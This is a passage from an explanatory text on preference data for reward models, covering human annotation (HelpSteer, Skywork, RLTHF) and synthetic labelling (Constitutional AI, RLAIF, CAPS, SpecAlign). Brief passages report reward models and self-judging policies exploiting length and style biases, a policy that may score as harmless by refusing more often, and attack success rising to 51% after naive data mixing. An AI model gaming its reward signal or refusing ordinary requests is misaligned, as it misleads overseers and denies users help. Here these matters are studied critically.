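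Annotation guidelines affect what the reward model learns. Nvidia told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on the resulting preference pairs picked the correct solution 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. Yet it had the best score of any model in the paper (94.0%) on the easy part of RM-Bench, where the correct response is also the longer or more heavily formatted one. Wang and colleagues think the style criteria may explain the poor coding results.

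### Qualifying annotators

Recruits for the original HelpSteer dataset took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. HelpSteer3 also required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the multilingual prompts. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

The 40,476 pairs received three to five judgements each, so each person contributed only about 19 to 32 judgements on average, not counting discarded tasks. It is hard to measure the quality of one person's work from so few judgements, so the project depended heavily on screening people before they started.

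Two vendors supplied the annotators. Scale AI's annotators compared the English responses and mostly chose the middle grade, "better". Annotators from Translated, a language-services company, compared the multilingual responses, and their ratings clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

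Reward models trained on the two sets also differed in how much response length affected their choices. Each picked a concise correct response over a concise incorrect one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was padded, the English model's rate fell to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The two sets differed in prompts, languages and vendors, so this gap can't be attributed to the annotators, but it is still a reason to record which vendor labelled each pair.

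### Judging

Nvidia's annotators first rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could mark both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

HelpSteer2 collected both ratings and comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A dataset built from the ratings alone would have recorded those pairs as ties.

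Annotators also wrote a short reason for each choice. Writing a reason makes a careless choice less likely and gives a reviewer something to check, but the reasons were less useful for training. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's reasons to train a model to explain its choice before naming the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%.

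Some errors occur however the annotation form is designed. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Either the response they read last made a stronger impression or stronger models happened to supply more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders to different annotators would have distinguished between these explanations.

Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* mentions a related question, raised by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. An annotator whose question reveals an opinion may favour the response that agrees with it. Splitting the two jobs would help, but it makes longer conversations impractical because someone has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

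### Second review and disagreement

A second reviewer can check the first annotator's work or judge the same responses independently. In the original HelpSteer project, reviewers checked finished work by hand, on top of automated checks. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, three to five people judged every pair independently. A reviewer who sees the first verdict and the reason for it can spot a mistake quickly but may also defer to that verdict. Independent judges can't defer to each other, but they cost more and someone has to combine their answers.

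Nvidia combined the grades for each pair with a fixed rule. Grades run from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three closest grades and dropped the pair if the highest and lowest of those differed by more than 2. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. For example, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which differ by up to 4, so they would drop the pair. Grades of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, and the researchers left such pairs out of reward-model training.

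They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often two annotators gave the grades $i$ and $j$ to the same pair, $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance, and the weight $w_{ij}$ grows with the square of the distance between the grades. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2 it rose at each step:

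| Data | Kappa | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 | Nothing |
| Three closest grades, no more than 2 apart | 0.843 | Outlying grades and 10% of tasks |
| The same, without overall ties | 0.878 | A further 22% of tasks |

Most of the rise comes from keeping only the three judgements that agree best. The 0.489 is a better guide to how well two new annotators would agree on a new pair. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but that figure also describes the data after they removed outliers and disputed pairs.

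The rule also treats splits unevenly. Among any five annotators, at least three favour the same response, and grades on one side are never more than 2 apart, so a pair with five valid judgements always passes the disagreement filter. If the grades are −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2, the rule keeps 1, 2 and 2. The record then lists the second response as "better" and does not show that two of the five annotators thought the first was much better. But a mild two-to-one majority, such as −1, −1 and 1, counts as no preference.

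### Rewriting poor responses

Nvidia dropped any HelpSteer3 pair that even one annotator marked as invalid. This prevents bad responses from being treated as good, but it also removes many of the prompts that models handle worst, where developers most need guidance. Letting annotators edit the chosen response, as Meta did for Llama 3, keeps those prompts in the data.

### Buying labels in weekly batches

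Developers who buy labels from a vendor go through many of these stages repeatedly. Lambert's example is the six-week, $500,000 contract described earlier. Before it starts, the buyer has to find a vendor with spare capacity, and vendors favour customers who are famous or likely to spend a lot. Buyer and vendor then agree on detailed written instructions covering priorities and unusual cases.

After each weekly batch, the buyer trains on the new pairs, evaluates the result and tells the vendor where annotators have misread the instructions or the instructions need changing. This only works if the buyer's training and evaluation software is ready on the first day. A buyer who takes three weeks to test the first batch will have received half the data, worth about $250,000, before the vendor hears of any problem.

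Lambert describes vendors who delivered what they had agreed to only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms also often forbid buyers from releasing the data or models openly, which is probably one reason so few human preference datasets are public.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guide the AI judges

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, collected 40 million preference pairs that others had published in more than 40 datasets and tried to work out which labels to trust. They call a label gold if a person has verified it, and silver if it comes from AI judges that have seen gold labels for similar pairs.

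Language models first described each pair in the smaller pool that people would work on. Each description gave the task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. People checked 500 descriptions and agreed with the task type in 96.2% of them and with the objectivity rating in 87.4%.

The first stage began with about 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset and ran for eight iterations, gathering up to a million pairs in all. Each iteration had four steps:

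1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to the silver pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model did badly.
3. For each retrieved pair, find similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them in the AI judges' prompt as examples. Several language models then judge the pair, each of them several times and with the responses in random order, and the program combines their verdicts into a silver label.
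4. Add the new silver labels, along with new gold labels from the annotators, and start again.

The number of pairs to retrieve in the second step depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose:

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The program retrieves eight similar pairs if the reward model gets a gold pair wrong, four at $p=0.6$, and only one at $p=0.9$. It judges similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the conversations and their descriptions. If the reward model keeps misjudging the accuracy of film summaries, for example, it will soon have many more of them to learn from.

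This resembles the uncertainty-based selection described earlier, but it starts from errors that people have confirmed. It can therefore find cases where the reward model is confident and wrong, if the gold set contains an example. The gold pairs aren't a fully independent test, though, because they also guide the AI judges whose labels train the reward model.

The second stage was fully automated and covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone. They kept a published label if this gold model and either the best first-stage reward model or the AI judges agreed with it. They used the judges only where the first-stage model disagreed with the published label. The whole process left 26 million curated pairs.

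They then reversed the labels on discarded pairs and trained on those as well. This raised the average score of their best reward model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the published labels were backwards. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the final number of pairs.

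### Which of Skywork's stages helped?

Most published procedures come as a package, with no test of each part. Liu and colleagues did test parts of theirs, by changing the first iteration and measuring the average benchmark score of the resulting reward model. The table combines two separate experiments:

| Who checked the new pairs | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
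| AI judges alone | +0.1 |
| People | +2.3 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| People who saw only the conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| People who also saw the AI-written description | +1.1 |
| People who followed the full protocol, with search and AI tools | +3.2 |

In the first experiment, AI judges working alone added only 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be random variation. Showing the judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points.

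The second experiment complicates the claim that people were responsible for the improvement, because people who worked unaided gained only 0.4 points. Each group of labels came from a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4 could therefore also be noise, and the increase from 0.4 to 1.1 is barely larger than that difference. Only the full protocol produced a clearly larger gain. It required annotators to look facts up in a search engine and to have a language model run any code, so the largest improvement came from checking the answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of search and the AI tools.

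These tests cover one iteration because repeating the whole process for every variant would have taken too long. An appendix compares all eight iterations with and without human guidance. Both versions started at 71.0. The version with human guidance reached 79.0, and the one using only AI judges and a reward model reached 74.2. Adding reversed pairs raised these scores to 83.0 and 74.5. This is stronger evidence than the one-iteration result because it covers the whole first stage and the gap was wider at the end than after the first iteration, but it tests human guidance only as a whole.

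The same team designed the method, ran the tests and did some of the annotation, and nobody outside the team has an incentive to find flaws. Most of the benchmarks were made by other people, which makes the tests more independent. But Liu and colleagues say that the benchmark pairs they reviewed tend to have a clear winner, and their own annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs. The benchmarks therefore favour the same kind of data as the method does, and a loss of accuracy on matters of taste would barely change the scores.

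All these tests also start from existing pairs, so they can't show what better prompts, fresher responses or rewriting would add. Another result does support careful human annotation in general. When the team trained a reward model on each public dataset separately, the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored 68.2, close to the 68.9 for all the public datasets combined.

### RLTHF: people check only the doubtful labels

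Skywork's annotators made examples for AI judges to follow. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), people instead correct the AI's mistakes. A language model labels every pair, and the researchers fit a reward model to those labels. If, for example, the language model chose response A but the reward model scores B 3 points higher, the label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels and is more likely to be a mistake.

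In each cycle, the method ranks all the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the AI's label. It keeps the label where agreement is strong and reverses it, without human review, where disagreement is strongest. People label the pairs with the next strongest disagreement. The next reward model trains on these human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable.

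On Anthropic's comparisons, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data, a little under 10,000 pairs. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised it by only about 1 point. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% of the data.

How the method used the labels mattered as much as which examples it gave people to label. In a test with a weaker AI judge, accuracy on Anthropic's data started at 75.0% and reached 87.7% after five iterations of the full method. When the method gave human labels no extra weight and kept doubtful AI labels, accuracy after five iterations was 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% with no human labels.

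However, Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers in these experiments from the stored datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they altered them first. To remove annotators' mistakes, they fitted a reward model to the original labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. A policy trained on the altered labels did win more often according to an AI judge, but every label now matched that reward model's predictions. The experiments therefore show how few labels the method needs to recover one reward model's predictions, which are more regular than people's choices. This probably explains the accuracies near 90%, when reward models normally predict Anthropic's original labels only 70-odd percent of the time. The claim that 6–7% of the labels can replace full human annotation still needs a test with real annotators.

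The method also misses errors that the AI judge and the reward model share. If the judge always prefers longer responses, the reward model will learn to do the same. The two will then agree on every pair where length misled them, so those pairs won't be sent to people for review. Xu and colleagues also ask people to check a sample of the labels that look reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to catch a judge that has misunderstood the task, but probably not one with a moderate bias.

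### Is disagreement an error?

Wang and colleagues say annotators might disagree strongly about a pair in HelpSteer3 because the task is too subjective or because some annotators missed something. Their rule discards the pair in both cases. This makes sense when some annotators missed a factual error, since one side is wrong. But if the task is subjective, the disagreement may be the most accurate information recorded about the pair.

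The practical case for removing disagreement is that contradictory labels can make a reward model rely on surface features, as well as cancelling each other out. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, and their reward models tended to rely on features such as formatting. Stating beforehand which preference each pair reflected seemed to help, though they describe these findings as under-studied. However, Stiennon and colleagues got better results by keeping low-confidence labels than by dropping them. Filtering for agreement also removes the evidence if a minority of users consistently wants something different. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own protocol may lose minority preferences, because annotators follow a guideline written for each pair rather than their own preferences.

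Developers can often test whether a disagreement is an error by having annotators research the question. Most annotators who disagree about a historical date should reach the same answer after looking it up, but more research won't settle whether a joke suits a wedding speech. Skywork's objectivity ratings put about three quarters of its pairs on the objective side. Developers could use these ratings to pick out factual disputes and resolve them by checking, while keeping the annotators' votes on the rest.

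Developers can keep the votes and still train the usual kind of reward model, using a three-to-two split as a target of 60% in the Bradley–Terry loss. Under Nvidia's rule, the same split could become a clear preference or a tie, depending on the grades. If developers store every judgement along with the final label, they can also change the rule later without paying for the annotation again.

### When is a label human?

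Nvidia and Skywork both describe their labels as human, but they mean different things by "human". Nvidia encouraged HelpSteer3's annotators to search the internet but banned language-model tools. Skywork let annotators consult models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, as long as a person made the final judgement. For many objective pairs, a language model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it.

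Liu and colleagues write that the annotator still read the responses "in general". Some judgements took as little as 10 seconds, which is too short to read two responses of a few hundred words each. In those cases, the annotator may have done little more than approve the AI's verdict.

If an AI's opinion comes first, the label may partly record the AI's taste. This may not matter much for mathematics, code and facts, because a correct label is useful wherever it comes from. Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on reasoning tasks. It matters more for tone, tact or humour, where people are asked for labels in order to learn what they like.

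It also affects comparisons between human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold pairs in several ways and counted how often the result matched the original:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

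Methods that combine people and AI appear to beat people working alone, but the comparison favours them because the original labels also came from people using AI tools. A fairer test would compare the objective pairs with independently checked answers, and the subjective pairs with new judgements from people who hadn't seen an AI's opinion.

A ban on AI tools avoids this problem only if annotators obey it, which is hard to check when thousands of them work remotely. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above their results, so even permitted research can expose an annotator to a model's answer. It is more practical to have annotators record a first choice before they see any AI output, and to store that choice with the AI's verdict and the final label. If annotators often change their first choice to match the AI's verdict and almost never depart from it, the final labels mostly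 reflect the AI's judgment.

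## How are preference pairs generated synthetically, and how do they compare with human ones?

A model can supply the responses in a preference pair, the label, or both. Models have written most of the responses since RLHF was first applied to language, including those in HelpSteer3, which has human labels. A preference therefore counts as synthetic only if a model supplied the label. Separating responses from labels helps when reading experiments, because a synthetic dataset can beat a human one through better prompts or responses even if its labels are worse.

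| Method | Who writes the responses | What decides which is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | The policy or a pool of models | A language model's verdict |
| Best and worst of several | Usually the policy | A reward model's scores |
| Order by construction | One model under two sets of instructions, or two models of different strength | How each response was made |
| Self-judging | The policy | The policy's own verdict |
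| Written criteria | A pool of models | A check against a stated rule |

### AI judges as annotators

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced Anthropic's harm annotators with a language model. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The assistant answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer several times, each time using a written principle drawn at random. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites.

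The next stage produces the preference pairs: the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question about which better follows a principle. The researchers mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, fitted one reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual. About ten principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, replaced tens of thousands of human judgements about harm.

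Annotators found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the two policies had learned from different standards. Anthropic's earlier annotators had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, whereas the researchers now told annotators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI labels are more accurate than human ones. It does show that AI labels make the standard easier to change, because researchers can rewrite some principles instead of collecting all the comparisons again.

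UltraFeedback, an open dataset from 2023, extended AI labelling to general requests. It contains four responses to each prompt, drawn from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4's ratings of each response on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Developers turn these ratings into pairs. According to Lambert, developers have since used the same kind of judge for evaluation and for scoring responses against written rubrics during reinforcement learning.

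*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed description of the labelling step in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, reads the instructions, the prompt and both responses, writes out some reasoning, and then answers "1" or "2". The program records the probability of each answer rather than just the choice, then runs the judge again with the responses swapped. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the label is the average, 0.6.

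The reward model trains directly on that 0.6, so the label can show a near-tie, which a single human click can't. However, the 0.6 is the judge's confidence, and the method doesn't ensure that it matches the share of people who would choose A.

Small changes to the judge's prompt affect how well it labels pairs, and not always as expected. On summaries, asking the judge to reason first raised its agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, although Skywork's judges improved when they saw gold examples similar to the pair being judged. Averaging over several samples of reasoning improved results slightly at Anthropic but worsened them at Google. Developers probably have to test the prompt against some human labels for each new task.

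### The same responses with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues also ran the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of label. They took OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, fitted one reward model to the original human labels, and fitted another to AI labels on the same pairs. The prompts and responses were identical. People then judged the resulting policies:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
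|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. On harmful prompts, people rated 88% of responses harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. A refusal counts as harmless in this test, so some of the difference could come from the model trained on AI labels refusing more often.

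The policies performed about equally well even though the judge matched the human label on only 78% of summary pairs and at most 69% of helpfulness pairs. Human labels are noisy too, and if the judge's and annotators' mistakes are both mostly random, both reward models rank responses in roughly the right order, with compressed score gaps.

The judge's 78% agreement rate is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from an easier test than the 73–77% for people that Lee and colleagues compare it with. They measured the judge only on summary pairs where the original annotator was highly confident, whereas the human figures include closer calls.

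PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy, was a much less accurate judge than the large model and matched only 62.7% of the human labels on summaries. The policy trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). I think label accuracy is a poor guide to how good the final policy will be unless one also knows whether the errors are random.

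The experiment is limited because the judge was the largest PaLM 2 model and had far more knowledge than the policy, which was the smallest. Developers of the strongest models have no larger model to use as a judge. The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved the policy. Combining both kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone. The clearest gain was in cost, as the researchers estimate that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling.

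### Best and worst of several samples

A developer who already has a reward model can use it to make more preference pairs. In West-of-N, which Pace and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new pair. The developer then trains a reward model on these pairs as well.

A reward model can learn from its own scores partly because wide score gaps are more reliable than narrow ones. If scoring errors are random and vary as much as real quality does, the higher-scoring of two random responses is truly better 75% of the time, while the top scorer out of eight is truly better than the bottom scorer about 96% of the time. This only works for random errors. If the reward model overrates length, the top scorer will tend to be one of the longest responses, and training on the new pairs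 will strengthen that bias.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what the Bradley–Terry loss learns from such pairs when the selection is always correct. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that a given response beats. If the best and worst come from separate draws of $N$ responses, and no single response is very likely, their result simplifies to

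$$r(u)=(N-1)\,\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. The fitted reward puts responses in the right order, but the gaps depend on $N$. With $N=4$, a response at the 90th percentile scores 6.6 points above the median response, which implies that people would prefer it 99.9% of the time. With $N=16$ the gap is 33 points. If people actually preferred the better response 70% of the time, the gap should be 0.85. Going from $N=4$ to $N=7$ doubles every score, with the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the KL penalty.

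In practice, the best and worst responses come from the same draw, so the better one is always preferred and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward model with bounded scores still approaches the separate-draw result as $N$ grows.

A larger $N$ also narrows the data, because most pairs then contrast an excellent response with a terrible one and few compare responses of middling quality. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ gave up to 10 points higher accuracy than $N=8$, but with few pairs the larger $N$ did better. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. Using $N=16$ took a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384). This trade-off suits a developer who pays people to pick the best response. If AI labels are cheap,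 a small $N$ with more pairs is the better choice.

The researchers also varied which responses could be selected. For safety, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones hurt it substantially. They attribute this to the reward model needing examples of flawed answers that fall between harmful and acceptable. All of these tests treated another reward model's scores as the truth, so they don't show how well the method works when the selector is biased.

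### Pairs ordered by construction

Some methods need no judge because the way each response is generated determines which one is preferred. For example, a developer can send a model the prompt "Explain tides in under 50 words" to get the chosen response, then send it again without the word limit to get the rejected one. The developer stores both responses with the full prompt and can use a simple program to confirm that only the chosen one is under 50 words.

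In every pair of this kind, the chosen response follows the instruction but is also shorter than the rejected one, so the policy may learn to be brief even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Mixing in prompts that require at least 200 words would break this correlation.

Developers can also fix the order by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. 2025 work on delta learning argues that the difference between the two can teach a policy even when neither response is better than what the policy already writes. If this is right, developers don't need excellent responses, as long as the chosen response is consistently better than the rejected one. The Allen Institute for AI used the approach to train its open model OLMo 3.

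A stronger model doesn't always write the better response, though. If it does so 80% of the time, a fifth of the labels are wrong. Random errors may be fairly harmless, but the two models also differ in vocabulary and formatting in nearly every pair, so the policy can lower its loss by imitating the stronger model's style. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, a 2026 paper discussed below, cites an experiment on safety training in which naively mixing responses from several models raised the success rate of attacks on the policy from 12% to 51%.

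### The policy as its own judge

In self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The improved policy then writes and scores the responses for the next round.

This could work because judging a response is often easier than writing one. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this using a related method that doesn't need preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, their judge rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the rating served as the reward. For the helpfulness task, the judge was the same model the policy started from, yet people preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's 66% of the time.

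They also compared this direct method with training a reward model on ordinary pairs, using the same small judge for both. People preferred the summaries from the direct method 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that fitting a reward model loses some of the judge's information and that the reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. The direct method avoids both problems but has to run the judge on every response.

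The judge stayed fixed in those tests. In a self-rewarding loop it changes each round, so a bias toward its own style can feed back into training. If that bias made answers 20% longer each round, they would be about twice as long after four rounds, and the judge's scores would not penalize the added length.

### Starting from a written criterion

An ordinary label doesn't record why one response won. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (CAPS), start from the reason and build the pair around it. Their method has five steps:

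1. A language model reads a criterion and writes prompts for which it should matter.
2. A pool of models writes 20 responses to each prompt.
3. One judge scores each response from 1 to 10 on the criterion, and a second judge scores its overall quality without seeing the criterion.
4. The program drops prompts where meeting the criterion makes too little or too much difference to the second judge's scores. The difference in average score must be between 0.5 and 2 times the typical spread within each group.
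5. It pairs responses that meet the criterion with ones that don't, and keeps pairs where the criterion seems to account for the difference in quality.

The last step uses a ratio. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between the two responses on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in overall quality,

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}$$

and the program keeps pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6. The chosen response must also be ahead on both scores.

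In one of the paper's examples, the criterion is to give several varied and accurate rephrasings instead of one. The generated prompt is a request for different ways to say "thank you for your help" in simple words, with a full set of options. One response lists ten, including thanks for "giving me a hand" and for "your support". Another lists five that mostly rearrange the words "thanks" and "help". The criterion judge scores them 9 and 5, and the blind judge scores them 10 and 9. The gaps between the two responses' scores are therefore 4 and 1, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1, and the longer list becomes the chosen response.

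The ratio can be 1 even when the criterion doesn't explain the whole preference. The chosen list is also twice as long, and length could account for the blind judge's entire one-point gap. The ratio would still be 1, because it equals 1 whenever the criterion gap is the larger of the two gaps. Wang, Lu and colleagues say they use the ratio only to rank pairs, not to measure how much of the preference the criterion causes.

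### 20,000 synthetic pairs against 35,000 human ones

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with direct preference optimisation on either 20,000 CAPS pairs or 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3:

| Benchmark | How it is scored | Before training | HelpSteer3 | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict) | A program checks explicit instructions | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench (strict) | The same, with different instructions | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
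| AlpacaEval | A language model compares responses, with a correction for length | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing v3 | A language model grades the writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

CAPS scored higher on all four, and also with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. But IFEval and IFBench mostly test explicit instructions, which are close to what CAPS trains on. Its prompt generator has to write requests that a response can't answer well without following the rule. The 2.7-point lead on IFBench is also small. Scores there move in steps of a third of a point, which implies about 300 prompts, so the lead is a difference of about eight prompts from a single training run.

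The gain in creative writing is much larger and has nothing to do with checkable instructions. But no person judged the writing, and the responses came from a pool that included much stronger models. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested whether plain imitation of stronger models could explain their results, and found that imitation slightly lowered the IFBench score. They don't report the same test for creative writing, where imitation seems a more likely explanation.

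The comparison also can't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. The synthetic data depend on the human judgements they are supposed to outperform, because a program extracted the general criteria from 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs.

A smaller experiment limits both methods to a similar amount of source material. A model trained on 6,500 CAPS pairs, generated using criteria from 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, scored 32.3 on IFBench. Training on the original 5,000 pairs gave 30.3, and training on 10,000 original pairs gave 31.3. Doubling the CAPS set to 13,000 pairs did not raise the score. Training on randomly ordered pairs from the CAPS response pool raised the score from 25.7 to 29.7, so much of the improvement on this benchmark may not depend on correct labels.

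The legal experiment, which used Chinese statutes as criteria instead of human preferences, is more persuasive on that point. On PLawBench, a test of practical legal work, training on random pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 41.3 to 33.4, while about 6,000 CAPS pairs raised it to 47.9 and HelpSteer3 raised it to 44.9. A legal answer can be fluent and reach the right conclusion under the wrong law, so labels based on the statutes carry information that a general impression of quality would miss.

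In medicine, a model trained on 2,000 CAPS pairs scored about the same on HealthBench (45.3) as one trained on HelpSteer3 (45.2). Producing those 2,000 pairs took nearly 900,000 generated responses and 5.4 million calls to the judges, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900, or less than a dollar per pair.

### SpecAlign: pairs from a rulebook

In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a whole document of rules, OpenAI's published Model Spec. They sample 8 to 13 rules at a time and rank them by priority, so that a judge can apply the higher-ranked rule when two conflict. One language model plans how to provoke a violation, a second writes the request, and a third, the defender, answers it. The judge then checks the answer, and the process runs up to five times.

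When the defender breaks a rule, its answer becomes the rejected response. The target model is then given the rules and answers the same request, and that answer becomes the chosen response. The stored prompt contains only the request, so the policy has to learn to follow the rules without being given them. GPT-5.2 made so few mistakes as the defender that it produced few usable pairs, so the researchers chose a model from the GLM family instead. Because the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, the policy might partly learn to avoid the defender's style.

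They built ten sets of rules, each with 277 to 720 preference pairs. Compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose for every model on every set. The average went from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The main benchmark was made for these same rules, so it strongly favours explicit instructions, which is appropriate if the aim is to follow a rulebook. They did not compare these pairs with human ones.

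The checks on the scoring are weaker than their high agreement rates make them look. Two doctoral students agreed with 96.9% of the AI judge's compliance scores, but they saw each score before saying whether they agreed. On the preference pairs, the students and GPT-5.2 agreed 95.6% of the time. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as separate from the judges that generated the data, but its cost breakdown lists GPT-5.2 as both judges.

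The tests of general ability are also hard to interpret. SpecAlign reports that Qwen3-8B scores 13.6 on IFEval before training, whereas Wang, Lu and colleagues report 82.3. A difference that large must come from how the test was run, so SpecAlign's small improvements on IFEval are weak evidence of any change in general ability.

### Judges' biases and their remedies

AI judges can favour a response because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues found this bias especially in smaller judges, and suggest it partly explains why agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model to 62.7% for the smallest. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant preference for one position, but doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge always picks the first response, the average is 0.5 and the pair doesn't show which response is better. HelpSteer2's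 human annotators may have had a similar bias.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels both wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Both still beat it after a correction for length, whereas the gains on the Stanford data disappeared. Developers can match the lengths of the two responses in a pair, or include enough pairs in which the shorter one is better. Correcting for length only in the evaluation reveals the problem but doesn't change what the policy has learned.

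A judge may prefer writing that resembles its own. Both CAPS judges were the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts. When the researchers replaced the blind judge with three models from other companies, the new judges reversed the order of 2% to 8% of pairs. This is reassuring, but the test had only 50 pairs, and models from different companies may share preferences that people don't have. Using several judges removes individual quirks but not these shared preferences.

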